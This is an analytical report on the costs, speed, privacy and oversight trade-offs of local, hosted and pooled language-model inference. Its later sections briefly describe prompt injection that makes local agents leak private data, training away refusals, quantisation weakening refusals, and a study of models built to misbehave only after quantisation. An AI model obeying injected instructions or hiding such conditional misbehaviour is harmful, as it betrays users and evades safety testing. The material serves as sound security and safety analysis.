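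Alvarez and colleagues work at Multiverse Computing, which sells a compression method that removes weights instead of storing them in fewer bits. Their compressed Llama, with 3.2 billion parameters, used half the energy on the MacBook and 62% less on the Raspberry Pi. They judged quality by how closely its answers resembled Gemini's in meaning, which is a weak test of correctness.

For fewer bits, the clearest measurements come from the iPhone 16 Pro. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran Qwen3 4B on it at three precisions.

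| Bits per weight | Power | Seconds per query | Energy per query | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.0 W | 92.5 | 1,110 J | 42.5% |
| 8 | 11.0 W | 55.2 | 607 J | 40.5% |
| 4 | 9.5 W | 36.8 | 350 J | 38.0% |

Going from 16 bits to 4 cut energy use by a factor of 3.2, or 69%, mostly because the phone finished sooner. Tests of eight models on a Mac and a B200 gave similar reductions, by factors of 3 to 3.5. Other studies have found smaller savings. Verma's 4-bit Qwen3 32B used 36% less energy than the 16-bit version with one user and 24% less with 64 users. Knoop and Holtmann measured a 41% reduction with NVFP4 on gaming cards.

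Nobody seems to have published measurements of the energy a laptop uses to run a model with ternary weights. Microsoft's twelvefold energy saving for BitNet was calculated rather than measured. Microsoft did measure speed, and BitNet ran 2.2 times as fast as the 16-bit Qwen. If the processor draws the same power for both, BitNet uses 55% less energy. The saving over a 4-bit model would be smaller.

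A MacBook of that type has a 58 Wh battery, enough for about 80 minutes of continuous generation at 43 W. The iPhone's battery holds about 14 Wh and would last roughly an hour and a half, or 140 queries, running a 4-bit model. Either battery is enough for occasional use, but an agent that works all afternoon needs a charger.

Heat may limit a phone sooner than its battery does. A phone has no fan, and it slows its processor when it gets too hot. Saad-Falcon and colleagues did not test how the iPhone's speed changed over a long session, so the twentieth query in a row may take longer than 36.8 seconds. A desktop card has fans, but all of the 350 W it draws ends up as heat in the room.

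### Waiting time

Hosted models are usually faster, though by less than the difference in hardware suggests. *This Is Taking Too Long* (2026) reports that two models finished a benchmark faster when hosted than on any of the local graphics cards tested. On OpenRouter, 17 standard offers of Gemma 4 31B ranged from 22 to 235 tokens per second, with a median of 51. The example card, at 40 tokens per second, would be faster than five of them, because providers give up some speed for each user to fit more users on a chip.

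The difference in speed is most noticeable with reasoning models. Generating 5,000 tokens takes about two minutes at 40 tokens per second and 21 seconds at 235.

Providers charge less for jobs that can wait. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists discounts of 30% for background jobs that may take up to two hours and 40% for those that may take up to eight. Delayed work presumably lets OpenAI fill chips that would otherwise sit idle. A home user can also put idle hardware to work by running a model overnight. Eight hours a night would raise the example card's utilisation from 2% to 33% and cut its cost from $33 to $2 per million tokens, provided that the user can use over a million tokens every night.

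### Falling prices

A buyer pays for a graphics card up front, while hosted prices keep changing. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, under half the price of Claude Mythos Preview. Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less than Fable 5. In September, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. If hosted prices halve every year, a buyer saves only as much in three years as they would have saved in 1.75 years at the starting price.

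Prices for hosted models may not keep falling. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to generate them is growing three- to fourfold. They call the comparison rough, but if it is right, providers will have less reason to cut prices.

Hosts of open-weight models may have little room to cut prices further. In Verma's tests, Qwen3 32B at 16 bits generated 2,236 tokens per second on an H100, which works out to $0.50 per million tokens if the chip costs $4 an hour. Most hosts charge less for Gemma 4 31B, a model of similar size. They presumably use lower precision or cheaper chips, since 16-bit weights fill most of an H100's memory and leave little for batching.

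A home card also becomes more useful after purchase, because each new open-weight model can run on it. Anyone who ran Qwen3.6 27B could switch to the much stronger Qwen3.8 27B for free. But hosting companies can offer the same model, usually within days, so this is more of an advantage over closed models than over hosted open ones.

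## What remains of the case for hosted or pooled inference?

Hosting companies can serve a model more cheaply than most people can at home because they can use each read of the weights for many users. Hosting also gives people access to some open-weight models that are too large for any home computer, and it lets a provider watch for misuse and stop it. However, a provider can usually read its users' prompts and can change the model without telling them. Pooled inference, in which several people run one model together, began as a way to use a very large model without depending on a provider.

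### Petals and the original case for pooling

In 2022 the BigScience project released BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, which take up 352 GB at 16 bits. Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022), in *Petals*, set out the options for a researcher with one graphics card. Reading the weights from RAM took at least 5.5 seconds per token, and reading them from an SSD took at least 22. Commercial hosts were faster, but they didn't let researchers inspect or change the model's internal computations. With Petals, volunteers each loaded a few of the model's layers and ran the whole model together over the internet.

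The user's computer (the client) holds only the vocabulary table, which it uses to turn each new token into a list of numbers. It sends the list to a server that holds the first layers. That server runs its layers and passes the activations to the server with the next layers, and so on down the chain. The client uses the last server's output to choose the next token. The design included quantisation from the start. On cards with 8 GB of memory, BLOOM needs 44 servers at 16 bits per weight and 22 at 8 bits.

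Each message is small. A model of about BLOOM's size sends 24 KiB per token between servers, which takes 2 milliseconds on a 100 Mbit/s connection. The network delay matters more, because a message takes time to arrive however small it is. A rough formula is

seconds per token = computing time + (servers + 1) × one-way delay

The next paper on the system, *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023), reports measurements that can test this.

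| Model and machines | Round-trip delay | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, three 16 GB cards | under 5 ms | 2.29 |
| Llama 2 70B, three 16 GB cards | 100 ms | 1.57 |
| BLOOM, three data-centre cards | under 5 ms | 1.66 |
| BLOOM, three data-centre cards | 100 ms | 1.23 |
| BLOOM, 14 servers in Europe and North America | varied | 0.83 |
| BLOOM, one card reading from RAM, best case | – | 0.18 |

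With three servers and a one-way delay of 50 milliseconds, the formula predicts an extra 200 milliseconds per token. The measured increase was 200 milliseconds for Llama 2 and 211 for BLOOM. The formula is less accurate for longer chains. With twelve servers it predicts an extra 0.65 seconds, but the measured increase was 0.95 seconds.

Volunteers can switch off their computers at any time, which erases the part of the KV cache stored there. Petals clients therefore keep a copy of the activations that each server received. If a server drops out, the client resends them to another server with the same layers, which rebuilds the missing cache. Borzunov and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM on four servers, making one transfer in 1,000 fail at random. Generating 1,024 tokens takes about 4,100 transfers, so fewer than 2% of attempts would finish without a failure.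 A program that restarted after every failure averaged 0.48 tokens per second, while Petals averaged 7.76. When no transfers failed, the restarting program was faster, at 15.5 tokens per second against 10.7 for Petals.

Privacy was a more serious weakness. Borzunov and colleagues warned in their 2022 paper that whoever runs the first layers can recover the user's text from the activations, and they advised people with sensitive data to use only servers they trust. A server could also return wrong results, by accident or on purpose. They suggested that servers could put down a deposit that they would lose if caught cheating. They also worried about a shortage of volunteers, because people could use Petals without contributing a machine.

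### Which of these reasons still hold?

Small models have removed the need for pooling in most everyday work. BLOOM, which took a chain of fourteen servers to run in 2022, scored 70.1 on the pronoun test WinoGrande in the Petals tests. Microsoft's ternary BitNet model scored 71.9 and needs about 1.1 GB of memory, so it fits on almost any phone. This is only one benchmark, and the two groups may have run it differently.

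The argument still applies to the largest open-weight models. Kimi K2 Thinking takes up about 600 GB even at 4 bits, so it would need a chain of at least 25 gaming cards with 24 GB each. If each message took 25 milliseconds, the 26 messages per token would take 0.65 seconds, which limits the chain to about 1.5 tokens per second. At that rate, a reasoning model would need nearly an hour to write 5,000 tokens. That is faster than most home computers can stream such a model from disk, but much slower than a hosted version.

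A pool of fewer, larger machines is faster. Six desktops with 128 GB of memory each could hold the model, and the same network delay would limit them to just under 6 tokens per second. If the machines are in one building, the delay almost disappears and the speed depends on the machines.

One good reason to want the largest models is that factual knowledge still depends mostly on size. But even the largest lack many facts. Li reports that a model with 1.6 trillion parameters can't reliably name the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

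### Pooling in 2025 and 2026

BloomBee, which extends Petals, is designed for jobs that can wait, such as processing a large set of documents, rather than for chat. In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 30B on three RTX 5090 cards in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, answering 32 requests at once. Sending data between the sites took 57% of the time, compared with 18% in a data centre.

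BloomBee splits the 32 requests into smaller groups, so a card can work on one group while the results for another are in transit. It also compresses the activations losslessly, which cut each transfer from 416 KB to 313 KB. On a simulated 20 Mbit/s connection, these two changes raised output from 38 to 67 tokens per second. That is 1.8 times the speed of Petals, but only about 2 tokens per second for each request.

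Speculative decoding ought to suit a slow network, because a chain that checks several guessed tokens in one pass needs fewer trips. BloomBee's developers found that it helped only on fast connections. At 250 Mbit/s it cut output from 95 to 75 tokens per second, even though the first server dropped the least promising guesses before passing the rest on. The servers still had to send activations for more tokens than they would without guessing. They give a formula for the bandwidth at which guessing starts to pay, which in simplified form is

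break-even bandwidth = requests × extra guesses per request × size of one activation ÷ time saved per pass

The tests ran 32 requests at once. With a single user, the servers would send about 1/32 as much data, so guessing could be worthwhile on an ordinary home connection.

Both BloomBee and its rival Parallax have a problem that their papers don't discuss. Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Parallax*, describe a program that decides which cards hold which layers. It prefers arrangements with a high value of

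score = copies of the model^α ÷ (computing time + servers per copy × delay between servers)

where α sets how much extra copies count. In tests, Parallax handled up to 3.6 times as many requests as an earlier system, HexGen. The model was Qwen3 32B at 16 and 8 bits, and the hardware was seven gaming cards. At 4 bits the model fits on one such card. Seven cards could then hold seven copies with no network between the layers, which would improve every term in the formula. The 4-bit version of BloomBee's test model also fits on one card. Parallax's abstract mentions "real volunteer nodes", but the seven machines were in data centres with an average delay of only 10 milliseconds, which is far kinder than a network of homes.

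Mesh LLM, a free program for pooling computers, comes closest to what Petals offered home users. It applies this lesson by running a model on a single machine whenever the model fits and splitting it only when it doesn't. It splits dense models by layer, and it excludes any machine with a round-trip delay above 80 milliseconds. According to its documentation, each token takes 8 round trips, so a chain at that limit would spend at least 0.64 seconds on each token.

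For mixture-of-experts models, Mesh LLM gives every machine the shared parts of the model, the most important experts and some of the rest. Each machine then answers without exchanging data with the others. This avoids the network delay, but a machine can't use an expert it doesn't hold, so its answers may differ from the full model's. The documentation doesn't report how large the difference is.

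Research institutions have found a more successful form of pooling, which shares requests between sites instead of splitting a model. *OpenTela* (Yao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that connects research computing clusters, mainly for Swiss universities. Each site runs whole models on whatever chips are idle, and OpenTela sends each request to a site running the requested model. Over 22 months it served 13 million requests and 15 billion tokens to more than 1,000 researchers.

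That is about 22 million tokens a day, which a few gaming cards could generate if they ran one small model for many users at once. But OpenTela's users wanted 142 different models at unpredictable times, and few people could keep that many ready at home. OpenTela lets users name the providers they trust and sends their requests only to those. This works among universities that already know each other, but users in a network of strangers have no such list to start from.

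*PlanetServe* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network of strangers' machines that hides who sent each request. Separate verification machines check the quality of the answers and give each provider a reputation, which addresses the Petals team's worry about wrong results. Hiding the sender can't do much for someone whose prompt contains their own name, since the machine that runs the model still has to process the text.

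### Sending only the hard questions to a hosted model

A person with a good local model can still use a hosted one for harder queries. A program called a router can estimate how hard each query is, then send the easy ones to the local model and the rest to the hosted one. iPhones already do this, with a small Apple language model handling simple requests on the phone and a larger one on Apple's servers handling the others.

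Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated routing on their million queries and found that it cut energy, computation and cost by 60 to 80% compared with sending everything to a hosted model that handled 16 queries at a time. A router that was right 80% of the time kept about 80% of the savings a perfect router would make, with no loss of quality.

A router can waste money by sending easy queries to the hosted model, or lower quality by keeping hard ones on the local model. Suppose the local model can answer 70 of 100 queries and the router classifies each query correctly 80% of the time. It sends 14 easy queries to the hosted model unnecessarily and keeps 6 hard queries that the local model gets wrong. So 62 queries stay on the user's machine, and up to 6 answers are worse than the hosted model's would have been. The router can maintain quality only by sending out every doubtful query, which reduces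 the savings.

Experiments with real routers do show a loss. In *RouteLLM*, Ong and colleagues (2024) trained routers to choose between GPT-4 and the open-weight Mixtral 8x7B. The routers could keep 95% of GPT-4's quality while cutting costs by 85% on a test of chat, but by only 45% on MMLU's knowledge questions and 35% on school maths. These models are old, but the pattern is likely to last, because a router saves least where the small model is weakest.

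A local model and a hosted model can also share a task. In *Minions*, Narayan, Biderman and colleagues (2025) gave a local model long financial, medical and scientific documents, and a hosted model that couldn't see them asked it questions. This cut the cost of the hosted model 30-fold, but the pair performed only 87% as well as the hosted model alone. The local model lost track of long texts and of instructions with several steps. When the hosted model instead broke the job into short questions about short passages, the pair performed 98% as well, and the cost was still 5.7 times lower than using the hosted model alone.

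Most of these savings come from using a smaller model, wherever it runs. A router that chooses between two hosted models also saves money this way, and hosted versions of small models often cost less than the electricity needed to run them at home. Privacy is a stronger reason to keep the small model local, but routing protects it less than it seems to. The router sends a person's hardest questions to the hosted model, and those may also be the most sensitive, such as questions about an illness or a legal dispute.

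### Are small models enough for agents?

Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues at NVIDIA argued in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that agents should use small models by default and call large ones only when necessary. They defined a small model as one that can run on an ordinary consumer device fast enough for one user, which in 2025 mostly meant models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

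Most steps in an agent's work are narrow and repetitive, such as choosing a tool, filling in a form or summarising a page. A large model's general knowledge is mostly wasted on such steps, and a small model costs 10 to 30 times less to run. Developers can also use an agent's logs to find recurring steps, train a small model on each group and gradually replace the large model. Belcak and colleagues studied three open-source agents and estimated that small models could take over 40 to 70% of their calls to a large model.

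These percentages are the team's own judgement. Nobody replaced the models and measured how many tasks the agents still finished, which is what a user would want to know. Small errors also add up over a long task. If one mistake ruins the work and mistakes are independent, then

chance of finishing = (chance of getting each step right)^(number of steps)

If any wrong step fails a 30-step task, a model that gets 99.5% of steps right finishes 86% of tasks, while one that gets 98% right finishes 55%. Real agents often notice a mistake and recover, so this calculation exaggerates the gap. But single-step tests can still make a small model look more reliable than it is on long tasks.

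The NVIDIA paper discusses the objection that hosts can serve large models cheaply by keeping their chips busy, and concedes that the economics depend on the case. A company that switches to small models also has to collect data, train several models and retrain them when its tools change. That makes sense for an agent that does the same job thousands of times a day, but someone who asks an agent for something different every day has no record of repeated tasks to train on.

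The argument is stronger for using small models than for running them on home computers, because a company can host small models in a data centre and also gain from batching. For a home user, newer small models weaken the objection somewhat, since Qwen3.8 27B handles long coding tasks far better than its predecessor. But no small model finished more than 24% of the tasks in the customer-service test described earlier.

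### Privacy and knowing which model is answering

A model on a person's own computer works offline, and its owner can keep using the same file for years. A hosting company can retire a model or replace it with a new version. Yao and colleagues give this as one reason governments and universities want to serve their own models. In *Mesh LLM*, McKelvey (2026) makes a similar case for companies, which lose control over when a hosted model changes and where their data goes. McKelvey writes for the maker of Mesh LLM's networking software, so the post is partly advertising, but the complaint is fair.

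Hosts of open-weight models may not serve exactly the weights that the developer published. Li cites a study by Gao and colleagues, who tested 31 hosted Llama services and found that 11 gave answers with a different distribution from those of Meta's own weights. The researchers sent the same prompts to each service and to a reference copy, and collected about ten answers per prompt from each. They then compared how similar the answers were:

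difference = similarity among the service's answers + similarity among the reference answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

If the service runs the same model, this should be close to zero. The test can't show whether a service's answers are worse or why the service differs. Lower precision or a software mistake could be the cause. The test could also miss some cases. Li cites a study by Cai and colleagues in which tests based on a model's text failed to detect quantisation about half the time. The services in Gao's study date from 2024, and hosts may have become more careful since.

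Most people who run models at home also use rounded weights, so their model differs from the published one. But they chose the file and can check it against the original, and it won't change unless they change it. This matters most to researchers who need to repeat an experiment and to companies that have tested a product with one model.

A local model keeps prompts from a hosting provider, but if it runs as an agent that reads email and browses the web, an attacker can hide instructions in a page that could make it send private data to a stranger. Such attacks often succeeded in the tests of local models described earlier. A hosted model that resists them better could be the safer choice for that kind of work, even though its provider can read the prompts.

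Some providers are trying to make users' requests unreadable even to themselves. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too hard for the iPhone's own model. Before sending a request, the phone checks that the servers run software listed in a public log, then encrypts the request so that only those servers can open it. Apple publishes the software so that outside researchers can examine it. According to Apple, the servers delete each request after answering it, and its own staff cannot look inside the servers while they run. Users still have to trust Apple's chips and the people who build the servers, but this is a much stronger promise than a privacy policy because outsiders can check a large part of it.

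The Petals team suggested in 2022 that special hardware or cryptography might one day protect their users. Private Cloud Compute is an example of the hardware approach. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) presents a cryptographic protocol that lets a person use an untrusted server while keeping the prompt secret and checking that the server did the computation correctly. If such protocols become fast enough, they would solve both the privacy problem and the problem of substituted weights.

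A simpler approach, described in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026), splits the model between a trusted local device and a single untrusted server, which receives activations instead of text. But activations from early layers can reveal the text, as the Petals team warned, so this protects a user only if the local device runs enough of the model.

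### Filtering misuse and recalling a model

A hosting company can limit misuse in ways that the publisher of an open-weight model can't. It can check prompts and answers for dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who keep making them. If someone finds a way around the model's refusals, the company can fix it for every user at once. It can also withdraw the model. Once a developer has released weights, people can keep using their copies even if the developer later withdraws the model. They can also train it further until it stops refusing, which takes far less computation than the original training.

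Strong privacy makes some of this harder for hosts too. A server that deletes every request can still run an automatic filter on each one, but it can't detect a harmful project that one person has spread over many innocent-looking questions.

Filters on hosted models may protect against dangerous uses only briefly. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models running on a single gaming card match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. If so, a filter only delays public access to a dangerous ability by about a year. After that, anyone with a card costing under $2,500 could use that ability unfiltered and unobserved.

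This seems too pessimistic for several reasons. The real lag is probably longer than public benchmarks suggest, for the reasons given earlier. A model that fits on one card also stores fewer obscure facts, which should make it less helpful for tasks that depend on specialist knowledge, although a user can partly make up for this by giving it a search tool or documents to read. Even a year's lag is useful if defenders use the time well. Software companies, for example, can use the best hosted models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good.

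Another counter-argument is less reassuring. People who want to misuse an open-weight model don't have to wait for it to fit on a gaming card. They can rent a data-centre chip for a few dollars an hour and run a much larger one. On this view, small models add little to the danger, because developers had already given up control when they released the larger weights. I find this mostly right for

 skilled people with money. It is less convincing for everyone else, since renting a chip leaves a payment record with a company that can close the account, and a home computer leaves none.

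Pooled networks are the hardest to oversee. In a public pool of home computers, no single company sees all the requests or can withdraw the model, and volunteers may run harmful requests for strangers without knowing it. OpenTela avoids much of this because it identifies its users and tracks their usage, as a hosting company would.

### Does compression weaken refusals?

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests and test those refusals at 16 bits, while most people at home run a version with 4 bits or fewer. Rounding could weaken the refusals for the same reason that it lengthened the reasoning in Lotfi and colleagues' tests. Rounding changes a model's predictions most where the model was already uncertain, as it is with borderline requests.

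Kharinaev and colleagues tested how quantisation affects safety in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models* (2025). They used six methods to make 66 quantised versions of four models and ran them on four sets of safety questions. Both post-training quantisation and quantisation-aware training could make a model less safe. No method was best across all the models, precisions and tests, but the versions made with quantisation-aware training tended to do worse.

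This kind of training usually preserves more of a model's ability. The last result is probably an exception because training preserves what its text covers. If the text contains no requests that the model should refuse, nothing in the loss preserves the refusals as the weights change. Training with the unrounded model as a teacher should reduce the problem, especially if the developer includes such requests in the text.

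In *Q-resafe* (2025), Chen and colleagues also found that rounding weakened refusals, and that brief training on safety examples restored them to about the original model's level with little effect on the rounded model's other abilities. Someone still has to repeat this training for each rounded version, and volunteers make many of the files that people download.

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) showed that a publisher could also deliberately release a model that behaves well at 16 bits but badly after a standard conversion to fewer bits. A safety test of the published weights would miss this, so testers need to examine the files that people run.

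These findings matter mainly to ordinary users, such as a school or a small business that expects a local model to refuse what the original would. They add little to the risk from determined attackers, who can remove the refusals from a 16-bit model anyway. Models released only in 4 bits, such as gpt-oss and Kimi K2 Thinking, largely avoid the problem, because developers can safety-test the same weights that people download.
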